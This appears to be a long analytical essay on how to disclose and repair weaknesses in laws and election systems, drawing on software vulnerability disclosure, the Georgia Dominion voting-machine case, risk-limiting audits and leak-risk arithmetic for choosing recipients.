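A government might have an honest reason to leave a legal weakness open, because a vague emergency power can be useful in a flood or an invasion that nobody foresaw. Ministers can defend the power before parliament on those grounds, but this does not justify hiding the finding from the legislators who could limit it.

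Similar doubts apply to a government that acts as coordinator. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for flaws, checking them and distributing patches (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, 2026). People who report flaws to it would reasonably want a guarantee that their reports cannot pass to agencies that collect flaws for their own use.

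### Reporting to a custodian who may profit

Parts of the software procedure work for institutions with little change. An auditor can report a finding privately, in writing, with a proposed repair. Anthropic sends a candidate patch with its reports where it can, and the Thuringia team similarly gave legislators replacement wording. An acknowledgement of the report is still useful, and a dated one makes it harder for a minister to claim later that nobody warned him.

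Deciding whom to tell first is a bigger problem. A software vendor may be slow to fix a flaw, but it rarely plans to attack its own customers. Suppose an auditor finds that a cabinet can postpone an election for as long as it judges public order to be at risk. The usual repair is to set a short maximum period and require a large parliamentary majority for any extension. If the auditor tells only the cabinet, he may be giving the idea to the people best placed to use it, and a cabinet that likes the idea will not propose the repair.

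In software, people who find a vulnerability often turn to a coordinator only after the vendor has failed to reply. An auditor of institutions should involve one from the start whenever the custodian could profit from the weakness. The coordinator must be able to publish without the custodian's permission, so the custodian cannot control its budget or its director's job. Coordination also should not rely on a single person, since GNOME had difficulty replacing one volunteer.

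The principle "presume benevolence" also needs changing. A political party could commission an audit and report only the weaknesses whose repair would hurt its rivals. Software vendors can largely ignore a finder's motives, because they can reproduce the flaw and the patch helps almost everyone. Legislators should still read a partisan auditor's finding, but also ask what the auditor searched and what else he found. A published list of commitments would at least show how many weaknesses the auditor had found.

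### Confirming a weakness that nobody can safely test

The security firms that checked Anthropic's findings could reproduce each flaw on their own machines. Flaws in voting machines can also be reproduced, and some manufacturers run disclosure programmes. An army can test part of its command rules in an exercise. But no one can let a cabinet try to postpone an election indefinitely in order to find out whether it could.

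Some countries let courts answer such questions in advance. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada advised the federal government, at its request, that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally. US federal courts refuse to decide hypothetical questions. Courts that do accept them usually hold public hearings, so asking a court ends the embargo.

A more discreet method is to have two groups of independent lawyers argue for and against the finding before a small panel. The panel only has to decide whether the abusive reading is arguable, not whether a court would accept it, because a plotter in high office may need no more than an arguable reading. Under this low standard, the panel will accept some weaknesses that no court would have recognised. It is usually still reasonable for legislators to clarify those clauses, provided the new wording does no harm.

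### Repairs that take power from someone

Fixing a weakness in a constitution often takes a power away from someone who uses it legitimately, whereas a patch to a web browser seldom removes anything its users value. In Thuringia, an extremist party could use a one-third veto over the election of judges to paralyse the constitutional court, but the same veto stops a majority from filling the court with its allies. In the United States, a 2022 reform made it harder to object to a state's electoral votes. This discourages frivolous objections, but it also stops a small group of legislators from forcing a debate on a sound one.

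For this reason an auditor should state who would lose power under each proposed repair, and the people affected should be able to respond before the vote. It also helps to ask whether the majority would accept the new rule if it were in opposition. Legislators could make a repair take effect only after the next election, so that they vote without knowing who will benefit, but the gap would stay open until then. If the danger is urgent, they could pass a rule that expires unless the next parliament renews it.

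Sometimes the best decision is to leave a weakness alone. Software maintainers mark some real flaws as "won't fix", for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the faulty code. A country may similarly keep the presidential pardon, even though a president could use it to protect accomplices, because it values mercy or wants a remedy for unjust convictions. The procedure should allow this outcome but require a public vote and stated reasons, so that a government cannot shelve a finding just by calling it an accepted risk.

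### Deadlines when a repair needs votes

Anthropic and Project Zero both shortened their disclosure deadlines because someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo. Anthropic added that AI models can help write the repairs. Only the first reason applies to published law, because a majority still has to pass an amendment even if an AI model drafts it in seconds. Keeping flaws in public law secret is therefore becoming less useful, although repairing them takes as long as before.

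A 30-day deadline for a finished repair would be unworkable for a constitution, since the parliament might not be sitting. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic already makes a similar exception in software. It will agree a timetable with vendors for flaws in critical infrastructure and for those that require a change to a shared technical specification, which many parties have to accept. Most institutional repairs also need many parties to accept them.

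Auditors can keep the fixed deadline but apply it to steps the custodian controls. They might give a government 30 days to reply and 90 days to introduce a bill or explain its refusal, with an earlier deadline if an election is close. If the government misses a deadline, the coordinator could first publish the general type of weakness and the government's failure to act. It would then publish the details if the first publication did not work and releasing them seemed more likely to lead to a repair than to abuse.

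Project Zero's refusal to argue about whether a flaw counts as fixed would be valuable in audits of institutions. A government could pass a token amendment and announce that it had solved the problem. If auditors published the finding regardless of that claim, opponents and courts could judge for themselves whether the amendment fixed the weakness.

The custodian can also take interim measures, as software vendors do when they switch off a faulty feature until a patch is ready. A cabinet could publish a binding commitment on how long it would postpone an election, or an election office could issue guidance that limits an official's discretion. Such measures restrain an honest custodian and his staff. They do little to stop a custodian who intends to break his word, though breaking a public promise would alert his opponents.

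### Auditing no faster than the custodian can repair

The backlog in open-source software suggests that an auditor should limit how many weaknesses to look for at once. If an AI-run audit found 300 real weaknesses and a parliament could pass ten fixes a year, the last fix would come after 30 years. Until then, someone would have to keep the list of remaining weaknesses secret, and the list could leak or a new government could inherit it.

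Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending one project many reports. Auditors of institutions should go further and limit the search itself. They could begin with the rules for the next election, report the worst few weaknesses, and examine another area of law only after legislators have dealt with those.

Searching slowly is risky because a plotter with his own model can search without waiting for parliament to act. The auditor should therefore search faster where many people can already read the rules, and more slowly where the documents are secret and the list of findings would be the easiest thing to steal.

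## Election-security findings: who was told and what followed

Because voting machines run on software, their flaws go through a disclosure procedure similar to the software industry's. But governments certify the machines, election offices maintain them, and losing candidates have reasons to distrust them, so politicians are among those who handle information about the flaws. The fullest record comes from the US state of Georgia, where a court kept a report on serious flaws sealed for almost two years.

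### The Georgia report

In 2017, voters and activists sued Georgia over its paperless Diebold voting machines, in a case now known as Curling v. Raffensperger. Judge Amy Totenberg ordered the state to replace the machines by the start of 2020. Georgia chose ballot-marking devices from Dominion Voting Systems. A voter makes selections on a touchscreen, and the device prints a ballot that lists them in text and in a QR code. The scanners count only the QR code. Most states keep such devices for voters who cannot easily mark a ballot by hand, but Georgia requires all in-person voters to use them.

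The plaintiffs also challenged the new machines, and in September 2020 the court let their experts test one. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on it. Halderman wrote in a June 2023 post that they found flaws in nearly every part of the device that an attacker could reach. The most serious would let someone who had broken into a county's central election computer spread malicious software to every ballot-marking device in the county.

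Halderman filed the report on 1 July 2021. Totenberg sealed it because she feared someone could use it to hack an election, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The table shows how knowledge of the flaws then spread.

| Date | Event | Who gained the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Lawyers and experts on both sides receive the sealed report | Georgia's secretary of state, who runs its elections |
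| December 2021 | The court tells the parties to share it with Dominion | Dominion, which could write a patch |
| February 2022 | The court lets the researchers give it to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | CISA, which could warn other states |
| June 2022 | CISA publishes an advisory on nine flaws | Election offices in every state that used the device |
| March 2023 | A federal commission certifies Dominion's updated software | States, which could install it |
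| June 2023 | The court releases the report with a few redactions | Legislators, voters and outside experts |

Vendors are ordinarily the first to hear about flaws in their software, but Dominion, the only company that could write the patch, waited five months to hear about these. The Daily Beast warned early on that the seal on the report might keep the manufacturer from finding a fix and could feed the conspiracy theories the judge hoped to prevent. Parts of 16 other states also used the device. Their officials were not parties to the lawsuit, and nobody could show them the details until the court allowed the report to go to CISA, seven months after Halderman filed it.

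Georgia soon asked Totenberg to unseal the report to clear up public confusion, according to Jessica Huseman's Votebeat column about the hearing. Totenberg called the political treatment of the report "out of hand" and refused to release it until she had seen proposed redactions. By June 2023 the plaintiffs, Dominion, CISA and Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, had all asked for its release. Halderman and Springall proposed the redactions to withhold technical details that would mostly help an attacker.

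CISA's June 2022 advisory, *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, had already given the public a shorter account. CISA named the nine flaws by type, said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election, and listed precautions. These included using locks and seals, keeping the machines off outside networks, and checking the printed text of ballots by hand after each election. California's election office passed the advisory to its counties the same day (California Secretary of State, *CISA Advisory*, 2022).

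Halderman thought the advisory contained too little detail for states to understand why the precautions mattered or which to take first. He had an interest in seeing his work published, but CISA itself asked to unseal the report, which suggests that the agency also saw some value in the detail.

### A patch that waited for the next election

Dominion's updated software entered federal testing in October 2022 and passed in March 2023. Georgia then announced it would not install the update until after the November 2024 presidential election. According to ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting system*, state officials said they had taken other measures to protect the machines.

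Georgia had some reason to be cautious about a statewide update, since Halderman himself had found that one installed in 2020 went wrong and left the devices easier to tamper with. But he argued that announcing the delay was worse than doing nothing, because attackers then knew which software the state would be using and had nearly 18 months to prepare. He knew of no effective steps Georgia had taken in the meantime. The state planned to check each county's software for alterations, but this could at best confirm that the machines were running the old, flawed version.

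Georgia and Dominion could also cite a more reassuring assessment by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that Dominion's lawyers had hired to respond to Halderman. MITRE did not have the machines or their software, so it assessed the attacks from his written descriptions. In its *Independent Technical Review* (2022), MITRE judged the attacks "operationally infeasible", assuming that election offices strictly and effectively controlled access to the equipment. More than 25 experts in computer and election security signed a letter urging MITRE to withdraw the review.

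Events in Coffee County, in the south of the state, had already disproved that assumption. Over several weeks in early 2021, local election insiders repeatedly gave outsiders access to the county's voting equipment. The outsiders copied the voting software, which later circulated widely. The breach came to light only through evidence in the Curling case. Democracy Docket connects it to the Trump campaign's effort to overturn the 2020 result.

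The copying took place months before Halderman filed his report, so the report cannot have prompted it. But the copying made the seal less useful, because anyone with the copied software could look for the same flaws. Halderman thinks the outsiders' access would have let them develop and test attacks. In the worked example of a certification gap, withholding a finding was safer only while the plotter had less than about a one-half chance of learning about the gap anyway. In Georgia that chance rose sharply once the software was circulating, but the court did not know this when it sealed the report.

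A plotter with a copy of the software would still need someone inside a county election office to let them in, as the outsiders in Coffee County had. An audit of the machines alone would miss this weakness. Election offices can reduce it by requiring two officials from different parties to be present whenever anyone opens the equipment, and by keeping a log that the state inspects.

The plaintiffs commissioned Halderman's assessment and Dominion paid for MITRE's, so CISA is a better guide than either. It confirmed the flaws and wanted them dealt with "as soon as possible". It also noted that an attacker would need physical access to a device, access to the county's central system, or a way to change files before staff loaded them, and that diligent offices could prevent or detect an attack.

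### How the lawsuit ended

The case went to a 17-day trial in January 2024. The state argued that trained poll workers would spot anyone tampering with a machine. According to Law360's *Curling et al v. Raffensperger et al*, it also argued that abandoning the Dominion devices would encourage people who denied the 2020 result. Officials responsible for a system can thus use the fear that others will misuse a finding as a reason not to act on it.

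Totenberg dismissed the case on 31 March 2025 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of personal harm required to sue in federal court. Georgia Secretary of State (2025) called the decision a "resounding vindication" of the state's elections. But Totenberg had not found the machines secure, and GPB, the state's public broadcaster, reported that she still had substantial concerns about them.

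She credited the plaintiffs with exposing the Coffee County breach. According to Robbins Firm's *Dominion Voting System Challenge Tossed After A Year Wait*, she also wrote that they had "no doubt played a part" in prompting changes to the law. In 2024 the legislature had voted to stop counting votes from barcodes after 1 July 2026. It later moved the deadline to January 2027, so Georgia used barcodes again in the November 2026 midterms. According to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026), a committee must recommend requirements for a new system by the end of January 2027, in time for the 2028 elections. If the state keeps to that timetable, it will replace the system more than six years after its lawyers first read about the flaws.

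Litigation got the researchers a machine to test, but it was expensive. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for nearly $6 million in legal fees, according to Clark Hill (2025), the firm that defended the state. Few people who suspect a flaw in a voting machine could afford such a lawsuit.

### Other ways to test voting machines

California had handled a similar problem very differently in 2007, when its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned university researchers to examine the state's voting systems. She published their main reports but withheld confidential annexes containing the details most useful to an attacker. Halderman, who took part, says the reviewers found ways to infect Diebold machines with vote-stealing software. California withdrew its approval of the system.

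The main reports gave enough detail for that decision, and only people repairing the machines needed the annexes. California could also act quickly because the official who commissioned the review decided which machines counties could use. Publication led to a repair in California, where officials wanted one. Georgia used the same Diebold models unpatched until the end of 2019, twelve years after the main reports became public, and its voters had to go to court over them.

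Members of the public have been taking voting machines apart since 2017 at the Voting Village, part of the annual DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. The event draws many people who would never get a contract to test a machine, and officials cannot suppress the findings. But findings are embargoed only if the finder arranges it, and the hackers work without the seals, locks and poll workers that an attacker would face in a real election.

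Manufacturers also run their own disclosure programmes, which accept reports privately. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) supports these programmes. In its notice about the Georgia flaws, the EAC (2022) said it hoped to set up its own programme and would meanwhile take reports from researchers who could not reach a manufacturer. It could therefore act as a coordinator, but it certified the machines and so has some reason to play down their faults.

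| Route | Who picks the testers | Who hears first | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2007 review | The state | The state | Main findings, without the annexes |
| The Georgia lawsuit | The plaintiffs, with the court's permission | Lawyers on both sides | At first almost nothing, later nearly everything |
| Voting Village | Anyone may take part | Whoever is in the room | Often everything, at once |
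| Manufacturer's programme | Researchers with access to a machine | The manufacturer | Usually an advisory, once a patch exists |

Disclosure programmes do not give researchers access to voting machines. Halderman describes his and Springall's work as the first comprehensive independent study of a widely used American voting machine in more than ten years. Federally accredited laboratories had tested the machine repeatedly, and the EAC said that none of the flaws the two researchers found violated the certification rules that applied to it. The EAC's newer standard requires testers to try to break into the machines.

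### When a flaw becomes evidence of fraud

In an election, a plotter can use a security finding without touching a machine, by citing it as proof that his opponents cheated. The blueprint argument doesn't cover this use because it is based on the assumption that he would exploit the weakness. He needs a real flaw, an expert's name to attach to it, and supporters who are disappointed by the result, but he doesn't need to know how the flaw works.

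After the court released the Georgia report, an anonymous forum user posted its list of principal findings. In the title, which began *They sure use a LOT of words in this 96 page report*, the user claimed that there had been election fraud in Georgia. Halderman had made no such claim. We can't tell from one post how many people misread him, but it shows how easily his findings can be misread.

Repairing the flaw does not remove this danger. Even after every county has installed the patch, someone who wants to discredit a past election can still truthfully say that the machines were vulnerable at the time. An embargo that ends with the repair therefore protects against an attack on the machines but not against a false accusation. Permanent secrecy is no better, because people can imagine that a sealed report contains proof of fraud.

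Careful investigators deal with this by separating three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Someone could alter votes | A test on a machine of the same type |
| Someone broke into the machines | Traces on equipment that officials used in the election |
| The announced result was wrong | Paper ballots that give a different result when people count them |

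Halderman and Springall found flaws in the voting machine they tested, but it held no data from past elections, so they could not have found traces of a real attack. Halderman acknowledges this and adds that nobody has produced credible evidence that hacking changed the 2020 result in any state. He also asks people who debunk conspiracy theories not to deny that the flaws exist, because false reassurance confuses the public and makes repairs harder to discuss.

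An auditor can state in the opening lines what the tests could and could not have detected, as CISA did with its sentence about the lack of evidence. Judges, journalists and officials who look up the original will then find the correction immediately, though a dishonest reader can still cut the sentence out.

### Why paper ballots make publication safer

Officials can answer the third claim, that the result was wrong, without knowing whether anyone hacked the machines. They need paper ballots that voters have checked and a hand count of a large enough sample. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and continue until they have strong statistical evidence that the announced winner won. If they don't find it, they count every ballot by hand.

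If the machines misrecorded 1% of the ballots and auditors compared 500 random paper ballots with the machines' record of each one, the chance that all 500 would match is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. In a very close race, an attacker could change the result by altering far fewer votes. If only 0.25% of the ballots were wrong, auditors would need to check about 1,200 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The sample needed hardly depends on whether the state has one million voters or ten million.

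Auditing paper records against the machine count works equally well against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. A published finding about a scanner is much less useful to a plotter in a state with good audits, because tampering with the scanner doesn't change the paper records. According to the Election Assistance Commission, more than 98% of American election jurisdictions now produce a paper record of every vote.

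Georgia's ballots are a harder case because a machine prints them. A hand count of the text could reveal malicious software that changed only the barcode. If the software changed the text too, the paper would match the false count, and only the voters could notice. Halderman and his students ran a mock election in which their devices altered one vote on every ballot, and only about 6% of the voters reported it. To reverse a margin of 0.5%, an attacker would need to alter slightly more than one ballot in 400. In a polling place with 1,000 voters, that is two or three ballots, and at the same 6% rate officials would receive about one complaint for every seven polling places.

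States can repair this weakness by having most people mark ballots by hand and keeping the devices for those who need them. Printing ballots without barcodes, which the Dominion device allows, also helps because voters can then see any change.

### Federal election security since 2025

CISA had become the main coordinator for American elections. States and manufacturers at first hesitated to tell it about weak points, fearing the details would get out, and agreed only because it promised confidentiality. In return, the agency tried to break into state systems to find flaws, rehearsed emergencies with officials and gave them secret briefings on foreign threats.

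Weeks into President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CISA, froze this work. ProPublica reports that every CISA employee who specialised in elections eventually lost their job or moved to another one. A DHS spokesperson said CISA had strayed from its mission into "electioneering". CISA as a whole lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* (2026). In August 2026, 85 days before the midterms, CISA held a call with state officials. Landers and Adams of PBS described the call as one of CISA's first broad contacts with them before the election. CISA issued a security plan in September, too late for most of the preparations.

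A few months into the term, political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it, and send the results to the White House, according to two former officials cited in *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine* (Mannix and Clark, 2026; republished by Salon, 2026). The appointees told CISA not to inform the manufacturer of any flaws. One of the former officials feared that the White House would keep the findings "in their back pocket" and use them to reject an election result it disliked. CISA's staff said they could not carry out the request, partly because the people with the right skills had just been laid off, and the appointees gave up.

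If they had gone ahead, the flaws would have stayed open and only the president's staff would have known about them. The staff could then have chosen when to reveal the flaws, for example the morning after a defeat. Intelligence agencies that keep software flaws secret at least go through a review board that weighs the danger to the public. An auditor who finds a flaw in a voting machine should tell the manufacturer and several election offices at the same time, well before polling day, so that no single official controls the timing.

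In May 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) took possession of Dominion voting machines from Puerto Rico's 2024 election and asked Mojave Research, a small security firm, to examine them. Reuters linked the operation to allegations that Venezuela had hacked the machines, but ODNI denied that these allegations drove its work.

Mojave found at least 12 serious flaws in commercial software on the system, all already known and with patches available. It also found reused passwords, disabled firewalls and active cellular modems. Election offices can fix such faults. The firm found no evidence that anyone had exploited them or changed a vote. This was better evidence than Halderman could offer because Mojave had examined equipment from a real election, but the firm called its report preliminary and wanted another six months to a year.

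Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* (2026) reports that Mojave briefed the White House around September 2025. The company was preparing for a larger contract, which was to include repairs before the midterms, when it received an order to stop. Its chief executive, Jason Wareham, believes this was partly because he would not say that Trump had won in 2020. He admits he has no direct proof, and ODNI has said that the contract ended because the analysis was complete.

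Wareham and a colleague presented the findings at the Voting Village in August 2026, three months before the midterms. Mojave's 100-page report was still unpublished. The White House had known about the flaws for almost a year, but the manufacturer, Liberty Vote, which had bought Dominion's election business, said it had not received the report. Mojave said it had been talking to Liberty and that the company planned no changes before November.

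### Flaws as grounds for federal control

Aaj News' *Trump officials tried to ban half of US voting machines* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a plan to have the Commerce Department declare parts of Dominion's machines a national security risk. At least 27 states used the machines in 2024. According to two people with direct knowledge, the idea came up while officials were discussing how the federal government could take control of elections from the states, which have the main responsibility for running them under the constitution. The officials included Kurt Olsen, a lawyer whom Trump had put in charge of investigating election-rigging claims. Olsen's larger aim was a national system of hand-counted paper ballots.

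Olsen's team took apart some of the Puerto Rico machines to look for components from hostile countries. They found one chip that the American company Intel had packaged in China, and others from Japan, South Korea and Malaysia. Olsen called the chips "East Asian" in his report, which the sources took as an attempt to hide how little he had found. Commerce Department officials considered the matter in September 2025 and took no action. Two sources said the plan collapsed because Olsen and his colleagues could not supply evidence to justify it. A White House spokesman called the reporting misinformation.

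If this account is right, the list of real flaws that Mojave had given the officials was not enough to justify a ban. They needed foreign code or signs of hacking, and the firm would not claim to have found either. It probably made the plan harder to carry out by insisting on the difference between what could happen and what had happened.

The same distinction mattered again in July 2026, when Trump gave a televised speech about Chinese interference in the 2020 election and released declassified intelligence. The White House (2026) said the records showed that someone had compromised voter rolls from at least 18 states. Its *Government Transparency Task Force Fact Sheet* (2026) quotes an intelligence warning that adversaries "could alter data" to stop people from voting. The warning was about what adversaries might do, and PBS found no evidence in the documents that any such attempt had succeeded.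 PBS also found that one document dated China's download of six states' voter information to 2022. Anyone can buy much of this information legally.

The release also damaged the system for reporting weaknesses. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Officials Asked Election Security Agency to Secretly Obtain and Hack*, the declassified records included material that states had given CISA in confidence, such as a log of activity CISA had monitored on an election day. Some state officials told ProPublica that they no longer trusted the administration enough to share information with the agency. A coordinator cannot keep an embargo if its superiors can publish whatever finders and custodians send it. States will probably need a coordinator outside the federal executive, perhaps run jointly by their election offices.

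Officials in one large voting jurisdiction met privately with manufacturers to plan what they would do if the federal government seized their voting machines or declared them unusable.

### The November 2026 midterms

On election day, 3 November, federal officials reported limited threats. Faulty equipment in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trump congratulated them at first, but six days after the vote he asked whether anyone believed the election was honest. "It's all about the machines," he wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Questions Whether US Midterm Elections Were 'Honest'*.

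Georgia, which still used the devices Halderman had tested, ran a record 20 risk-limiting audits. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to begin the random selection. Officials counted more than a million ballots by hand, and their counts matched the reported results 99.98% of the time, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). A separate review of images of 4.2 million ballots found 204 discrepancies, none of which would have changed a result. Only 14 were on ballots from the marking devices.

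These checks are good evidence that the scanners counted the printed ballots correctly. They could not detect a device that printed the wrong choices in both text and barcode, so Georgia still has a reason to replace the system.

Routine checks also caught a real mistake in Seminole County, Georgia, where the state noticed about 388 more voter check-ins than reported ballots. The county had not finished processing one precinct's memory card. Once it did, a Democrat's 58-vote lead in a state legislative race became a Republican lead of about 262, according to IBTimes UK's *Georgia Election Result Flips to Republican After Uncounted Memory Card*. Before the result was certified, officials could use the check-in records, scanner tapes and ballots to show what had gone wrong, though someone who read only that headline might suspect fraud.

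Wyoming's legislature, worried about the state's counting machines, ordered a hand count of 5% of the ballots in certain races. All 23 counties confirmed the machine totals. In Campbell County the auditors found ten discrepancies and traced all of them to the people counting by hand, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). The audit was an inexpensive way to answer a public accusation, since the counties that gave a cost put it at between about $70 and $500.

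Such accusations show some signs of losing their appeal. News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) reports that, the day after the election, a Republican county official in Arizona told his party that its election denialism had to stop. Trump based his own complaint on the polls and the size of the early vote, not on any particular flaw, so he could have made it even if Halderman, CISA and Mojave had never published anything.

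## Who should see the findings

The third premise of the blueprint argument is that the finding reaches a plotter. Anyone can read a published finding. A confidential one reaches him if somebody leaks it, if he steals a copy, or if the auditors send it to him without knowing his plans. A short list of recipients lowers the first two risks, but the weakness may go unrepaired if the list leaves out people needed to fix it.

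### Confidential audits do leak

In October 2016 Norway's auditor general sent parliament a classified report on how poorly the police and armed forces were protecting important sites. The auditor general's office wrote a less detailed summary for the public, but two ministries insisted on keeping it secret. According to the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget, 2017), the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv published the summary's conclusions in March 2017 and the whole summary a day later.

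The Edge Markets reports that a Malaysian parliamentary committee received an interim audit of 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment fund, in July 2015, and that information from the audit later leaked. In Canada, a House of Commons committee investigated a May 2006 leak and found that the government's security policy set no specific procedures for handling the auditor general's draft reports.

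These audits covered building security and spending, and there is no sign that the leaks helped anyone seize power. But these are only the leaks that became public. A plotter who received confidential findings, unlike a journalist, would keep quiet about them, so nobody knows how often this happens.

### How leaks add up

Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a finding. The chance that none of *n* recipients leaks is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 10% for five recipients and 55% for forty.

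A parliamentary committee can easily involve forty people, such as ten members with three assistants each. To keep the total risk of a leak at 10%, each person's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.26%, or one in 380.

The risk of a leak depends as much on how long a finding must stay secret as on how many people know it. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking a finding in a given year, the chance that at least one of five people leaks it within ten years is 64%. If the custodian repairs the weakness in 60 days, the chance of a leak before the repair is under 2%.

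Real leaks are not independent. The formula overstates the risk if a single event, such as a scandal, would make several people leak at once, and understates it if people become more careless when they learn that dozens of others have the document.

If very few people receive the findings, they may all do nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each recipient has a 40% chance of getting the weakness repaired. The chance that it goes unrepaired is then 60% with one recipient, 36% with two, and about 8% with five. Each extra recipient helps less than the one before, but still adds almost two percentage points to the risk of a leak.

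If a leak would do as much harm as inaction, the auditors should share the findings with seven recipients. If a leak would do three times as much harm as inaction, they should stop at four, and if it would do ten times as much, at two. These numbers apply only if the recipients act independently. Two officials who answer to the same minister count as little more than one recipient.

### Comparing the recipients

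The table compares the bodies that might receive a finding. The answers are generalisations, and a particular weakness can change them.

| Recipient | Can it repair the weakness? | Could it profit? | How likely is a leak? | Who can hold it to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Yes for regulations and orders, but it needs the legislature for statutes | Yes, often more than anyone | Low by accident, but it can release findings selectively | Legislature, courts and voters |
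| Audited institution | Yes for its own practices and equipment | Individual insiders could | Moderate, as many staff may need to know | Its superiors and the auditors |
| Legislative committee with opposition members | It can propose laws and changes to parliament's rules | The majority could, and sometimes every party | High, because members have political reasons to leak | Parliament and voters |
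| Courts | Only when someone brings a case | Seldom | Low until a public hearing | Higher courts |
| Inspector general | No, but it can investigate and recommend | Seldom | Low | Whoever can dismiss it |
| Independent coordinator | No, but it can publish | Not directly | Low, though its files attract thieves | Whoever wrote its mandate |
| Public | Only through votes and pressure | Some members could | The finding is already out | Nobody |

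The audited institution usually has to see a finding, because its staff can correct the auditors' mistakes. But they may not believe the finding. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes tests in which Defense Department testers took control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools. Officials running the weapons programmes still believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

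Courts are useful once someone tries to exploit a weakness, but a judge who had already read the confidential finding would have trouble appearing impartial in the resulting case. Auditors should therefore usually withhold findings from courts and help the likely plaintiffs prepare.

Inspectors general investigate a government department from the inside and can often read its restricted documents. They are suitable recipients for findings about military or police rules, provided the executive cannot remove them at will. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night.

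Of the bodies in the table, only a committee with opposition members can propose a law and also has members who would lose if the government abused the weakness. It is also the most likely to leak, so its chair and one senior opposition member might receive a dangerous finding before the rest of the committee.

### When the custodian is the suspect

The main difficulty is that whoever is entrusted with the findings may be planning to seize power. If the government always receives findings first, it can hide them from everyone else.

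The 1MDB audit dealt with money, but it shows how a government can control an audit of its own conduct. The prime minister, Najib Razak, chaired 1MDB's board of advisers. In March 2015 the cabinet decided that the audit would go straight to parliament's Public Accounts Committee instead of through the normal procedure, according to Free Malaysia Today's *1MDB audit report ‘secret’ until tabled in Parliament* (2016). In March 2016 the auditor-general made the final report an official secret because of an earlier leak.

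The committee's chairman said the secrecy would last until the committee presented its own report to parliament. After it did, Malaysiakini reports, a minister told parliament that only the committee was meant to see the audit and that the government did not need to present it. Opposition members of the committee had read the audit but risked prison if they revealed it. A new government lifted the secrecy after winning the May 2018 election, and Malaysian courts later convicted Najib of corruption.

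The auditor-general had a reasonable motive for secrecy because his interim report had leaked. An official acting in good faith can therefore still protect a custodian who is acting in bad faith.

American senators have had a similar problem with findings about voting machines. After the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) took Puerto Rico's machines, the senators sent their *Follow Up Letter to DNI Gabbard re elections briefing* (2026) in February, asking for an urgent explanation. In June, their *Letter to ODNI DOJ FBI DHS and NSA re Election Security Briefings* (2026) asked five executive branch agencies to share any intelligence on "supposedly unresolved voting system insecurities".

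In a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post, ODNI says it has "broad statutory authority" to coordinate intelligence on election security. The Brennan Center argues that ODNI should get involved only when it has concrete evidence of foreign influence. Even if ODNI is right about the law, legislators who want to fix a flaw need to be able to learn about it without asking the executive whether it exists.

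### Recipients with opposed interests

The most direct answer is to send each finding to several people who could not all profit from it. Forethought recommends this for information about AI projects that is too sensitive to publish. It would share the information with executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors.

The right mix of auditors depends on the weakness. An opposition party has good reason to want limits on a government's power to postpone an election, but it offers little protection when all the parties benefit from a weakness, as Cameron alleged they did from ineligible members of parliament in Australia. In such cases, the auditors should include somebody from outside parliament.

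The auditors should send the findings to all recipients on the same day and tell them who the others are. A minister who knows that an opposition member has the same findings can no longer count on surprising the opposition. The recipients also need a right to speak. If Malaysia's rules had allowed committee members to go to a judge once the government broke its word about the audit, the opposition members could have done more than keep a copy.

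Opposition parties can misuse findings too. A party might leak a finding to embarrass the government, or keep quiet about it, hoping to use it after the next election. An extremist party that wins seats has the same claim to a place on the committee as any other party. A government could also abuse any power to decide which parties are trustworthy enough to read audits.

Auditors can reduce the risk without judging the parties. They can wait to send a finding to the full committee until a repair is ready, so that a hostile member has only days to use it. If that member's party then votes against a harmless repair, voters will be able to see how it voted.

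### A deadline and a coordinator

The second answer is to set a deadline, after which an independent coordinator publishes the findings if the custodian has done nothing. The main objection is that nobody elected the coordinator, whereas a government answers to voters for the country's safety and may have sound reasons for secrecy that it cannot explain in public.

A majority of the six-member presidium that presides over Norway's parliament made this argument in April 2017, when a committee asked parliament to declassify the summary that had already leaked. They said that only the administration had an overview of the threats, and that it could best judge whether harmless facts became useful to an enemy when combined. They feared that if parliament overruled the ministries, the ministries would show it and the auditor general less in future, and that declassifying a leaked document would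 encourage people to leak others.

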